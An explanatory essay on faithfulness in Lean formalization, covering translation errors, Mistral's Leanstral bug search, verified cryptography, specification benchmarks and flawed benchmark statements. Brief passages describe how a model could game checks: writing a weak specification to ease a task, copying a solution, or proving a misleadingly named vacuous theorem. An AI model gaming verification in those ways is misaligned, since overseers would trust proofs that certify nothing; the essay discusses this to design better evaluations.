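A formal statement is faithful if it makes the same claim as the text it translates. According to Jana and colleagues, this means using the same definitions as the source, without adding assumptions or dropping conditions. *Paper2Lean*, a 2026 paper about a system that formalizes research articles, has reviewers judge each statement in the context of the full article, because authors often state an assumption once and rely on it for pages.

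Faithfulness relates a formal statement to its source. Compiling, being true and being provable are properties of the formal statement alone, and none of them settles whether it is faithful. The theorem about odd integers shows this:

| Informal claim | Formal conclusion | Compiles? | True? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of two odd integers is even | `Even (a + b)`, over ℤ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
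| The same | `Even (a + b)`, over ℚ | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same | `Odd (a + b)`, over ℤ | Yes | No | No |
| The sum of two odd integers is odd | `Odd (a + b)`, over ℤ | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row gives a faithful translation of a false claim, which someone needs to discover that the claim is false. A faithful statement can also be unprovable without being false. For example, the continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of integers and smaller than the set of real numbers. It can be stated faithfully in Lean but neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms.

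When the translation includes a proof, Jana and colleagues set four conditions:

- **Type-correctness:** Lean's kernel accepts the code.
- **Completeness:** the proof contains no `sorry` or other placeholder.
- **Semantic correctness:** the formal theorem states exactly what the informal one does.
- **Proof faithfulness:** the formal proof follows the strategy of the informal one and adds no assumptions.

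Lean checks type-correctness and completeness. The other two conditions involve the English text, so a person or a model must judge them. A further reason Lean can't check proof faithfulness is that its kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, as *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains in a study of Euclid's *Elements*. The paper therefore requires each step of the formal proof to match a particular sentence of Euclid's, in the same order. Once experts have confirmed that the individual steps are faithful, a script can check their order and whether each step comes after the results it cites.

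### The rule of direction

Let P be the claim the author intended and F the formal statement. If Lean accepts a proof of F, and F implies P, then P is also true. If Lean accepts a proof that F is false, and P implies F, then P is also false. Without the relevant implication, the proof leaves P open.

| Relation between F and P | A proof of F | A refutation of F |
|---|---|---|
| Each implies the other | Establishes P | Refutes P |
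| Only F implies P (F is stronger) | Establishes P | Leaves P open |
| Only P implies F (F is weaker) | Leaves P open | Refutes P |
| Neither implies the other | Leaves P open | Leaves P open |

Two of the altered statements from the previous section illustrate the middle rows. Let P be "every subgroup of a cyclic group is cyclic". Adding `[Finite G]` makes F weaker than P, so a counterexample to F would have refuted P, but a proof of F leaves infinite groups open. Omitting `[IsCyclic G]` makes F stronger than P, so a proof of F would have proved P, but the four-element group that refutes F is not cyclic and therefore does not refute P.

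Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHADOWBENCH* that added assumptions generally weaken a statement and omitted ones generally strengthen it. In their tests on advanced mathematics, the best system produced 110 theorems that compiled. Their checks confirmed that the formal statement and the intended theorem imply each other for 20 of these, only that the formal statement implies the intended theorem for 5, only the converse for 20, and neither implication for the remaining 65. Only 25 of the 110 were therefore shown to establish the intended theorem, since that requires the formal statement to imply it.

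A mistranslation can therefore be acceptable for some purposes but not others. Someone who wants a certified theorem can use a statement that is too strong, provided that Lean accepts a proof of it. Someone looking for errors in a text can't rely on such a statement, because a refutation of it might not apply to the text. Mistral trained Leanstral 1.5 to disprove statements as well as prove them, so when it disproves its own draft formalization, the error may be in the source or only in the draft.

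*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the first error in an informal proof. It tries to prove steps that look sound and refute steps that look suspicious, but it counts Lean's result only if the formal version passes a check for faithfulness. On 350 olympiad problems, the system gave exactly the right answer 81% of the time. With a relaxed check, this fell to 71%, slightly below the 72% that the same language model scored when it judged the proofs directly, without Lean.

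Any two true statements imply each other, so the rule is useful only when the argument from F to P is much easier than proving P from scratch. The *lf-lean* project had to take this into account. There is no exact boundary. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, use the claim that the integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 is positive as an example. Nobody would object to a translation with 1 + x² instead of x² + 1. The integral equals 1/4, so "1/4 > 0" is also equivalent to the claim, but most readers would not accept it as a translation.

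A faithful formal statement must therefore imply the original and be implied by it, and it must also be recognisably about the same thing. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) make the same reservation about their own Lean proofs of equivalence, which show that two statements are true under the same conditions but not that they make the same claim.

### How translations go wrong

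*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) reviewed about 2,000 faulty translations and sorted their errors into 28 types. Many of the errors involve a missing assumption, a changed domain or a Lean rule that differs from ordinary mathematical usage.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates a dropped hypothesis with the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its endpoints, such as the interval from 0 to 1. A faithful version is:

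```lean
theorem attains_max (K : Set ℝ) (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The conclusion is that, for some x in K, f x is at least as large as f y for every y in K. Without `hne`, the theorem would also cover the empty set, which is compact but contains no x, so the statement would be false. Swapping the quantifiers gives `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`, which lets x depend on y. This is true of every function, continuous or not, because x can be y. A model could prove it in one line, and the theorem would still be named `attains_max`.

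Changing the domain can change whether a statement is true. "For every number there is a smaller one" is true of the integers but false of the natural numbers, which start at 0. One translation that Zhang and colleagues examined required a group to have the same structure as the integers modulo 2p under multiplication. No group does, because 0 has no multiplicative inverse, although the integers modulo 2p do form a group under addition.

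Other errors come from library conventions. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type, so Lean and Mathlib supply values where ordinary mathematics has none. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0, and division by 0 gives 0. Division of natural numbers also discards the remainder, so 7 / 2 is 3.

Some theorems remain true under these conventions. For example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for real numbers even when c is 0. Other theorems become false. On paper, "if a/b = 0 then a = 0" is true because writing a/b assumes that b is not 0. In Lean, a = 1 and b = 0 is a counterexample unless the translator adds that assumption.

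A convention can also make a hypothesis vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies it. Consider the claim that if n is a natural number and n − 5 is negative, then n is at most 3. It is false, since n could be 4. But Lean accepts this proof:

```lean
theorem small (n : ℕ) (h : n - 5 < 0) : n ≤ 3 := by
  omega
```

In Lean, n − 5 is never below 0 for a natural number n, so no n satisfies `h` and the theorem is vacuously true. The tactic `omega`, which handles arithmetic with whole numbers, finds the contradiction and completes the proof. Changing ℕ to ℤ restores the intended meaning and makes the statement false. To look for this kind of error, one can try to prove `False` from the hypotheses alone. If Lean accepts the proof, the hypotheses contradict each other, but a failed attempt does not rule out a contradiction.

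The opposite error is a condition that always holds. This is equivalent to omitting the condition, but a reader skimming the code will still see something that resembles the original.

### A set of matrices and a loop

Zhang and colleagues documented two such failures in translations of university textbooks by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both translations compiled, but most of the human reviewers rejected each one.

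The first concerns a set G of real n × n matrices, which is nonempty and closed under products and inverses. The textbook calls this a matrix group and asks for a proof that G contains the identity matrix. On paper the proof is short. Take any matrix A in G. Its inverse is also in G, and so is the product of the two, which is the identity. The agent's translation had the same hypotheses and conclusion as this version:

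```lean
theorem one_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

This statement follows the English almost word for word, but it is false. Singular matrices have no inverse, and Mathlib defines A⁻¹ as the zero matrix for them. Let G contain only the zero matrix. Then G is nonempty, the product of zero with itself is zero, and the inverse of zero in Mathlib is zero. All three hypotheses hold, but for n ≥ 1 the identity is not in G.

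The textbook excludes this case implicitly, because a set containing a singular matrix cannot be closed under inverses in the ordinary sense. Adding the hypothesis that every matrix in G is invertible repairs the translation. By the rule of direction, the agent's statement is too strong. It implies the textbook's claim, so a proof of it would also have proved that claim, but its refutation does not count against the textbook. The error is easy to miss, and one of the three reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10.

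The second case comes from complex analysis. Let g be an analytic (complex-differentiable) function on a connected open region Z of the complex plane. A logarithm of g is an analytic function G such that g(z) = e^(G(z)) throughout Z. According to the textbook, g has a logarithm exactly when g is never 0 and takes every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without touching 0. Mathematicians call such a loop null-homotopic in the plane without 0.

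The condition about loops is essential. Let Z be the plane without 0 and let g(z) = z. This function is never 0 on Z, but it has no logarithm there. It takes the unit circle to itself, and the circle cannot shrink to a point without crossing 0.

With one variable renamed, the agent translated the condition as:

```lean
∀ x : Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
  ∃ δ : Path (g x) (g x), Path.Homotopic δ (Path.refl _)
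```

`Path x x` is a loop that starts and ends at x, and `Path.refl` is the constant loop, which never moves. The code introduces a loop γ in Z but never uses it. It should require the image of γ under g to be shrinkable, but it only requires that some shrinkable loop δ exist at g(x), and the constant loop is always one. The second error is that `Path` here refers to the whole plane, so δ may pass through 0. Every loop in the plane can shrink, so the condition would have held for every γ even if the agent had correctly used its image.

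The translated theorem therefore claims that g has a logarithm exactly when it is never 0, which g(z) = z disproves. Removing the condition weakens one direction of the original equivalence and strengthens the other. The implication that starts from g having a logarithm is weaker because it now concludes only that g is never 0. The converse is stronger because it now assumes only that g is never 0, and it is false.

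### Sources that leave room for interpretation

In the extreme value example, the English sentence omits the assumption that the set is nonempty. A word-for-word translation would leave out `hne` and be false, yet *The Faithfulness Gap* counts only the version with `hne` as faithful. *Paper2Lean* allows a translator to restore an assumption that the source's context supports, but not to add one that narrows the claim, even if the proof would fail without it. Experts applied this standard to 494 items from 20 papers and found 21 of them unfaithful, although Lean had accepted complete proofs throughout.

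Sometimes the source is wrong. Two of the textbook statements in *Beyond Compilation*, both about products of compact spaces, are false when one space is empty and the other is not compact. Claude Opus 5.5 added the assumption that the spaces are nonempty, while GPT-6 Astra translated the text literally. Zhang and colleagues counted neither choice as a translation error. Someone checking the textbook needs the literal version, while someone building a library needs the repaired one.

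A text may also be too vague to have a single correct translation. Two other statements in the same collection use the term "matrix group" without defining it, and mathematicians use it both for any group of invertible matrices and for one that is also topologically closed. For such cases, *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) adds a third label, "not decidable", to "faithful" and "unfaithful". Judges may use it only when the source is underspecified, not because the Lean syntax is unfamiliar or the theorem is unproved.

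A clear source can still have several faithful translations. Textbooks often number the terms of a series from 1, while sequences in Lean usually start at 0. Reviewers accepted a translation that used Lean's numbering for a theorem about rearranging series, because the shift does not change the claim. The `CommGroup` version of the cyclic-group theorem is another example.

Reviewers disagreed about a translation that expressed part of the claim only through a type. The exercise was to show that the map taking x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it preserves the group operation and never sends two different elements to the same place. The translation stated only that `MonoidHom.inl`, Mathlib's name for this map, is injective. The type `MonoidHom` already guarantees that the map is a homomorphism. Two of three reviewers rejected the translation. It covers both properties,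 but half of the exercise was to prove that the map is a homomorphism, and Mathlib has already done that.

The most serious difficulty is that a statement's meaning may depend on definitions elsewhere. One translation about infinite series used Mathlib's `HasSum` for convergence. For real numbers, `HasSum` requires absolute convergence, meaning that the series still converges when every term is replaced by its absolute value. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges in the ordinary sense but not absolutely. The textbook assumed only ordinary convergence, so the translation assumed more than the textbook did and was too weak. Two of three reviewers accepted it, and a later check in Lean revealed the mistake.

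The risk is greater when a model writes the definitions itself, as in the model card's reachability example. A theorem can look right while a definition above it reduces the key concept to `True`, Lean's proposition that always holds.

### The case for formalizing whole theories

Min and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim to formalize whole theories, including their definitions, notation, lemmas and proofs, rather than isolated statements. Translating a single statement looks manageable, they argue, because people have already built the library it depends on. In Euclidean geometry, the best method they cite translated 71.4% of theorem statements correctly, but only after people had formalized the axioms and definitions. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, is a single statement, but formalizing its proof took 11 years. They also argue that new mathematics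 often requires new concepts, as Galois needed groups to show that no general formula with roots solves equations of degree five.

They respond to three objections, including the claim that informal reasoning is enough, since language models solved difficult olympiad problems in 2025 without formal proofs. They answer that machine-checked proofs let people and AI systems build on each other's work without reading every line. To the objection that research should concentrate on proving theorems, they reply that a prover needs a statement to start from, and that writing the specification is already the bottleneck in hardware verification.

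The objection with the most practical support is that translating one statement at a time already works. People break a theorem into small lemmas, and an agent formalizes them in order. An AI-assisted project used this method to formalize a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks. Min and colleagues respond that the project relied on Mathlib's existing definitions, and that experts had to write a plan so detailed that it was closer to Lean than to a textbook. Their response is convincing for fields that Mathlib barely covers, but less so where the definitions already exist.

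Their claim that no current method attempts the lower layers may be too strong, at least outside geometry. Jana and colleagues cite Meta's AutoformBot, which has formalized 26 textbooks, although its developers consider human involvement essential.

Formalizing a whole theory tests its definitions through the many theorems that depend on them, because a wrong definition will often make some expected result impossible to prove. But an error in a definition also affects more theorems. The faulty definition of "cyclic" from the previous section, which covers only finite groups, would pass many of these tests. It would fail only when someone tried to prove something about an infinite group, such as that the integers are cyclic.

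## Specifying programs: the Rust bug search and the AVL tree proof

Proving something about a program in Lean requires a Lean version of the program and a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. The specification becomes a theorem about the Lean version. The specification can misstate its source in the same ways as a mathematical translation, but often there is no written source. A library may come with a short description and a few tests, and its developers never wrote down the rest of what they wanted.

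Cryptography is an exception because public standards describe its algorithms in detail. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, against Lean translations of those standards. One example is `reduce`, a short Rust function that finds the remainder when x is divided by 3,329 without using division, which is slow. It multiplies x by 1,290,168 (2³² / 3,329, rounded up) and drops the last 32 binary digits to get the quotient, then subtracts 3,329 times the quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671.

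In slightly simplified notation, the specification is:

```lean
theorem reduce_spec (x : U64) (h : x.val < 6658) :
    ∃ r, reduce x = ok r ∧ r.val = x.val % 3329 := by
  sorry
```

`U64` is the type of whole numbers that fit in 64 binary digits, from 0 to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. `x.val` is the value of `x` as a natural number, a type with no upper limit, and `%` gives the remainder. The assumption `h` is a precondition, a condition the input must meet. The conclusion is that the function finishes without an error and returns the correct remainder.

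The precondition comes from a comment in the Rust code, and without it the theorem would be false. Because 1,290,168 is rounded up, the quotient becomes too large when x is large enough. This first happens at x = 2,173,836, where the function computes 653 instead of 652. Subtracting 2,173,837 from x would then give a negative result, which `U64` does not allow.

### How Aeneas represents overflow

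Ho and colleagues did not write the Lean version of `reduce` by hand. A program called Charon extracts the Rust compiler's intermediate form of the code, and a second program, Aeneas, translates that into Lean. Rust has strict rules about which parts of a program may change a value at any given time. Aeneas relies on these rules to replace each change in memory with a function that returns the new value. For `reduce`, the result looks roughly like this:

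```lean
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let y ← x * 1290168
  let q ← y >>> 32
  let z ← q * 3329
  x - z
```

The type `Result` represents a calculation that may go wrong. According to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), it has three cases: `ok` with a value, `fail` for a panic (Rust's term for stopping with an error), and `div` for a program that never finishes. Each arrow passes the value from a successful step to the next step, but if a step fails, the whole function returns `fail`. A step fails if its result is too large for its type (an overflow) or if its result in `U64` is negative. Unlike with Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 therefore fails in Aeneas's `U64`, and anyone proving that a function succeeds has to rule that case out.

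Ho and colleagues list raw pointers and concurrency among the Rust features that Aeneas cannot handle, and someone has to write models by hand for functions that use them.

### Mistral's bug search

Mistral AI combined Aeneas with Leanstral 1.5 to search for bugs automatically. After Aeneas translates a project into Lean, Leanstral infers what the developers intended and writes properties that the code should have. It tries up to four times to prove each property. If all four attempts fail, it tries up to four times to prove the property's negation.

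The second round matters because a failed proof attempt could mean only that the problem was too hard for the model. A property typically covers every input that meets its preconditions, so a proof of its negation shows that at least one of those inputs violates it. If the proof includes a specific input, a developer can run the original Rust program on it.

Mistral tested 57 repositories. The search flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to genuine bugs, and 5 of these bugs had not yet been reported on GitHub. Fewer than one flag in four led to a bug, but a person can check 47 flags in a reasonable time. Mistral does not say how many properties Leanstral wrote, proved, or could neither prove nor refute.

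### The bug in varinteger

The one bug that Mistral describes is in varinteger, a Rust library for storing whole numbers as varints, which use fewer bytes for smaller numbers. Negative numbers need special treatment because the way computers usually store them would make them look like very large positive ones. The standard solution is zigzag encoding, which turns positive numbers into even ones and negative numbers into odd ones, as described on the npm page for *signed-varint*, a similar JavaScript package. A number n becomes 2n if it is zero or positive and −2n − 1 if it is negative.

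To decode a value v, a program can therefore return v/2 if v is even and −(v + 1)/2 if v is odd:

| Original number | Encoded value v | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −(1 + 1)/2 = −1 |
| −2 | 3 | −(3 + 1)/2 = −2 |
| 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 | 18,446,744,073,709,551,614 | v/2 gives the original |
| −9,223,372,036,854,775,808 | 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 | v + 1 does not fit in 64 bits |

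The last row contains the smallest signed 64-bit integer, which zigzag encoding turns into the largest unsigned one. The `sign` function in varinteger computes `value + 1`, which overflows for this input. A debug build, which developers use for testing, crashes. A release build, which they ship to users, discards the digit that doesn't fit, so `value + 1` becomes 0. If the rest of the function follows the usual rule, it returns 0 instead of −9,223,372,036,854,775,808, without any warning.

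Other decoders avoid the addition. The one in *femtopb 0.4.2*, another Rust library listed on docs.rs, halves v, discards any remainder, and flips every binary digit if v was odd. Halving the largest value this way gives a 0 followed by 63 ones, and flipping the digits gives a 1 followed by 63 zeros, which is how a computer stores −9,223,372,036,854,775,808.

Mistral says that testing and fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of generated inputs) would typically miss this case. That is true of inputs chosen uniformly at random, since only one in about 18 quintillion triggers the bug. But programmers know that errors are common at the limits of a type's range. The tests in *pack-io 0.9.0* on docs.rs encode and decode nine signed numbers, including the smallest the type can hold, and another library there has a similar test. Such a test would probably have exposed the error in varinteger.

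Finding this bug also required little insight into what the developers wanted, because almost any function should finish without crashing. Aeneas makes the possibility of overflow explicit at every addition. Mistral doesn't say what property Leanstral wrote, but "`sign` succeeds for every input" would have been enough.

### False alarms and missed bugs

Mistral does not explain why the other 36 flags did not count as genuine bugs. Leanstral may have written properties stronger than the developers intended. For example, it might require a sorting function to keep equal items in their original order when nobody needs that. By the rule of direction, refuting such a property does not show that the code has a bug.

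A missing precondition has the same effect. If Leanstral had generated a specification that ignored the comment above `reduce` and required the function to work for every x, it could have disproved that specification with x = 2,173,836. But the failure at that value would not be a bug if the rest of the program only calls `reduce` with numbers below 6,658.

The fault may also have been in the Lean model. Aeneas uses axioms for some functions in Rust's standard library, and an incorrect axiom could make correct code appear to fail. Mistral's figures don't show how common any of these causes was.

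The search also can't show that a repository is free of bugs. It would miss a bug if Leanstral never wrote a property that the bug violates, if all eight attempts failed, or if Aeneas couldn't translate the code. Nobody knows how many bugs the 57 repositories contain, so the share that the search found can't be calculated.

Leanstral could also prove a property that is too weak to reveal a bug. Here are two possible specifications for `sign`:

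```lean
theorem sign_succeeds (v : U64) : ∃ r, sign v = ok r := by
  sorry

theorem sign_odd (v : U64) (r : I64) (hv : v.val % 2 = 1)
    (h : sign v = ok r) : 2 * r.val = -(v.val + 1) := by
  sorry
```

`sign_succeeds` is false because of the overflow. `sign_odd` gives the exact decoding rule for odd values, but its assumption `h` limits it to inputs for which `sign` returns a result. If `sign` follows the usual rule on those inputs, `sign_odd` is true, and Leanstral could prove it without revealing the bug. `plus2_spec`, in Mistral's Rocq example, has the same limitation because it assumes the program finishes.

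### Inferring intent from the code under test

Mistral's method is partly circular, because Leanstral generates the properties from the code and then checks the code against them. If the model only described what the code does, the code would always pass. An accurate description of `sign` would include its failure on the largest input, and nobody would learn that this failure is a mistake.

The search can still work because code contains clues about its purpose even when it has bugs. A function's name and type suggest what it should do. In varinteger, `sign` handles all odd values except the largest in the same way, so its failure on the largest looks like an accident. Comments, documentation and tests can provide more clues, although Mistral does not say whether Leanstral used any of them.

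They would not have helped much with varinteger. docs.rs' *Crate varinteger* lists ten public functions with a line or two about each, and `sign` is not one of them. The description of `signed_encode` mentions writing "at a specific offset", which appears to be a copying mistake, since `signed_encode_with_offset` does that and has the same description. The only example in the introduction in docs.rs' *varinteger 1.0.6* encodes and decodes the number 1000. Neither page states that decoding should reverse encoding, though any programmer would assume so.

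Even that assumption would not catch every error. Suppose a developer had mixed up the zigzag rule in both the encoder and the decoder, using odd numbers for positive integers and even numbers for negative ones. Decoding would still reverse encoding, and the names, comments and tests might all match the code. The mistake would become apparent only when another program tried to read the data or someone compared the code with the published format.

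Ho and colleagues avoid the circularity by writing the specification from the standard, without reference to the Rust code. They keep the Lean text as close to the standard as possible, ideally line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. Lean can run these specifications, so the team can test them on official examples with known answers. They also prove general properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

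AI agents write most of the proofs and help translate the standards, but experts still review the specifications. For a new algorithm, an agent takes about a week to write the specification, code and proofs, and people take a few days to review the work. This approach requires a detailed standard, which most software doesn't have.

### Tests as a source of specifications

Some programmers write tests that resemble theorems. An ordinary test checks a single case, for example that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. A property-based test states a general rule, such as "the output is in order and has the same elements as the input", and the computer checks it on many generated inputs. Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026) automatically translate such tests into Lean in *FVSpec*.

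The team collected 7,413 distinct property-based tests from 497 public Python repositories. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later 4.6, translated 2,623 of them (35%) into Lean, often in several versions, which produced 9,415 challenges. Each challenge contains one or more theorems to prove or disprove.

These specifications come from working engineers who were not thinking about formal proof, so they are somewhat independent of both the model and the code. However, this process has no equivalent of Aeneas, so the agent also has to translate the Python program. It produced a complete Lean version in 59% of the challenges. The others have only a placeholder, so their theorems are about a function whose contents are unknown.

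The team estimated the quality of the translations with a score called structural faithfulness, which compares features of the test and the Lean version, such as their parameters and the number of conditions they check. The median was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dougherty and colleagues caution that a high score does not guarantee that the two mean the same thing, and they give an example that scored 0.75.

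The original test concerns a program that stores each emergency alert under a reference, so a new alert with the same reference replaces the old one. Some messages delete alerts. In the Lean version, the store is a list that only grows, and the alerts have no content. The theorem states that adding a series of alerts to an empty list produces that same series. This is true, but it doesn't cover replacing or deleting alerts.

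The agent had not seen the code for the store, because the software that gathers related code found none for this test. That should have lowered the score, but the formula gives full marks for related code when the software finds none, as it did in 40% of the challenges. The agent also missed the precondition that no two alerts share a reference. The test's input generator enforced this rule, but the generator was outside the test itself. A specification inferred for Mistral's search could miss a precondition in the same way.

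Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 attempted a sample of 200 challenges. On average they solved 70% of those labelled easy and 49% of those labelled hard.

### Scoring a specification against a reference

Researchers can measure how well a model writes specifications by comparing them with trusted ones. *VERINA* (2025), a set of programming tasks in Lean, checks whether a generated specification is sound (it rejects wrong outputs) and complete (it accepts right ones). Suppose a model specified only that zigzag decoding gives negative results for odd inputs. This specification is complete but not sound, since for the input 1 it accepts the correct answer, −1, but also −5. VERINA first has language models try to prove both properties against the trusted specification, and can also test them with examples of correct and incorrect outputs.

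*CLEVER* (2025) has 161 problems, each with an English description and a human-written specification that is hidden from the model. The model writes its own specification and must prove it equivalent to the hidden one. It then writes a program that must satisfy the hidden specification rather than its own, so it can't make the programming task easier by writing a weak specification. CLEVER also avoids specifications that contain a working solution, which a model could copy instead of solving the problem.

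According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, most benchmarks for verified programming supply the specification, so they do not test whether a model can write one. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) found that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 Lean tasks with specifications supplied and up to 50 model calls per task. Mistral's bug search is harder to assess because Leanstral wrote the specifications and there was no reference to compare them with.

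### The AVL tree proof

Mistral's other example of code verification concerns the running time of code for an AVL tree, which stores items in order so that a program can find any of them quickly. Each item has up to two branches below it, with smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other. OpenDSA's online textbook chapter *The AVL Tree* explains that the heights of the two branches may differ by at most 1. When an insertion or deletion breaks this rule, the program rearranges part of the tree so that the rule holds again.

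The rule keeps the tree shallow. An AVL tree with a million items has at most 28 levels, while an unbalanced tree could have a million. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of items, written O(log n).

Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 proved that insertion and deletion take O(log n) time in a real AVL tree implementation. For insertion, the model showed that the number of steps is at most 48 times the height of the tree, plus a constant. It then proved that the height grows logarithmically with the number of items. The proof took 2.7 million tokens, and the agent had to compact its conversation 22 times. Much of the work was going through the different ways a tree can need rebalancing.

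What these results mean depends on what counts as a step. Lean has no built-in measure of how long a function takes, so the implementation uses a type called `TimeM`, which pairs each result with a running count. Mistral does not say where its version comes from, but CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, has a type of the same name. In CSLib's version, the programmer adds to the count with a command called `tick`. For example, this function looks for a number in a list:

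```lean
def member (x : ℕ) : List ℕ → TimeM ℕ Bool
  | [] => pure false
  | y :: ys => do
      TimeM.tick 1
      if x = y then pure true else member x ys
```

The function returns `false` for an empty list. Otherwise it adds 1 to the count, compares x with the first item, and continues with the rest of the list if they differ. The count is therefore the number of items it examines. If the programmer deleted the line with `tick`, the function would return the same answers, but its count would always be 0. Lean would then accept a proof that searching a list of any length takes no time. According to CSLib's documentation, the library does not check these annotations against the operations the code actually performs.

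People can also reasonably disagree about where the ticks belong. Yingchareonthawornchai (2025) suggested this kind of counting for CSLib in *Proposal on Time Complexity*. His example, a function that merges two sorted lists, counted one step for each item it placed in the merged list. Alex Meiburg, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that computer scientists usually count comparisons. For the lists [1] and [2, 3, 4], the original version counts 4 steps and Meiburg's counts 1, although both produce the same list.

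Shreyas Srinivas objected to the whole approach: "He who controls the ticks determines the complexity." Srinivas noted that a programmer could do a lot of computation in an ordinary function, where it would not be counted, and preferred a design in which programs can reach the data only through operations that the system counts automatically. Fabrizio Montesi thought that this would make the code more complicated and that clear warnings would be enough at first. *CSLib* (2026), the paper that presents the library, acknowledges that users could get the annotations wrong by accident.

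Mistral does not say where the ticks are in the AVL code or who put them there. An insertion needs only one or two comparisons at each level, so a bound of 48 suggests that the code also counts many smaller operations. If it counts all of them, the theorem is a meaningful guarantee about the algorithm. If it omits a slow operation, such as measuring a branch's height by visiting every item in it, the real running time could be much longer than the theorem implies.

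A bound on running time also doesn't prove that insertion is correct. A function that ignored the new item and returned the tree unchanged would meet the same bound. Ruling this out would require a second theorem, stating that the new tree contains the new item and all the old ones.

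## What Leanstral's published benchmark scores measure

Mistral AI's evidence for Leanstral 1.5 consists mostly of July scores on five benchmarks, fixed sets of problems used to compare models. Four of them start from theorems that people had already translated into Lean, so the model only has to prove them. The fifth, FLTEval, also requires the model to write definitions.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it must produce | Who wrote the formal statements | Score in July 2026 |
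|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 school-competition and textbook problems in Lean | Proofs | Researchers | 100% on both halves |
| PutnamBench | 672 problems in Lean from a university competition | Proofs | A team at the University of Texas at Austin | 587 solved (87%) |
| FATE-H | 100 graduate-level algebra problems in Lean | Proofs | Five Mathlib contributors | 87 solved |
| FATE-X | 100 harder algebra problems in Lean, with any missing definitions | Proofs | The same five | 34 solved |
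| FLTEval | Tasks from real changes to a Lean project on Fermat's Last Theorem | Proofs and new definitions | Project contributors, though Mistral doesn't say which parts the model sees | 28.9 with one attempt, 43.2 with eight |

### Proofs of supplied statements

The Lean versions of miniF2F problems often include the answer. In one problem from a 1987 American contest, contestants had to find the value of 3x²y², given that x and y are integers satisfying y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. The Lean theorem, reproduced in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025), already states that the value is 588, so the model only has to prove that this is correct.

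PutnamBench is harder. *PutnamBench*, the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that no method tested solved more than 1% of the problems. Users of the benchmark are strict about not changing its statements. For example, *The Three Horsemen*, G-Research's account of running AI agents on the benchmark, includes a prompt that lets the agent complete the proof but forbids it to change any supporting definition.

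The FATE benchmarks cover abstract and commutative algebra, which are closer to research mathematics than competition problems are. For *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) had nearly twenty postdocs and PhDs help choose the problems. Five Lean specialists then formalized them, and two reviewers spent more than 20 hours each checking the results. In FATE-X, 38% of the problems need concepts that Mathlib lacked, such as Gorenstein rings. The specialists also wrote the missing definitions, an average of 2.4 for each of these problems, whereas an autoformalization system would have to write them itself.

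The best models that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2025 solved 3% of FATE-H and none of FATE-X, even with 64 attempts at each problem. PhD students and postdocs in algebra scored 73% on FATE-H and 21% on FATE-X. They had two and a half hours for five problems and could answer in ordinary mathematical language. Leanstral 1.5 beat both human scores, though the conditions were very different. Mistral doesn't state how many attempts or tokens Leanstral used on FATE.

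Jiang and colleagues call their results "formalization accuracy" because most of the models they tested first worked out a proof in ordinary language and then rewrote it in Lean. The phrase doesn't refer to accuracy in translating statements. Most failures occurred in the rewriting step, often because a model cited theorems that Mathlib doesn't contain. A high FATE score is therefore some evidence of skill at turning an argument into Lean, which proof autoformalization also requires. But the model comes up with the argument itself, and the benchmark accepts any valid proof, whether or not it follows the informal version.

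### Errors in the benchmarks

These benchmarks supply the Lean statements, so any translation errors come from the people who wrote those statements. Ospanov and colleagues found discrepancies between the English and Lean versions of more than half of the problems in miniF2F, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements.

Sixteen of the original statements were impossible to prove. In one problem, a real number r satisfies ∛r + 1/∛r = 3, and the task is to show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The Lean version wrote the cube root as r^(1/3), which Mathlib defines for negative r as half the cube root of |r|. If r is about −143.55, Mathlib's value is about 2.618 instead of the usual −5.236, and 2.618 + 1/2.618 ≈ 3. This r therefore meets the assumption, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative and cannot equal 5778.

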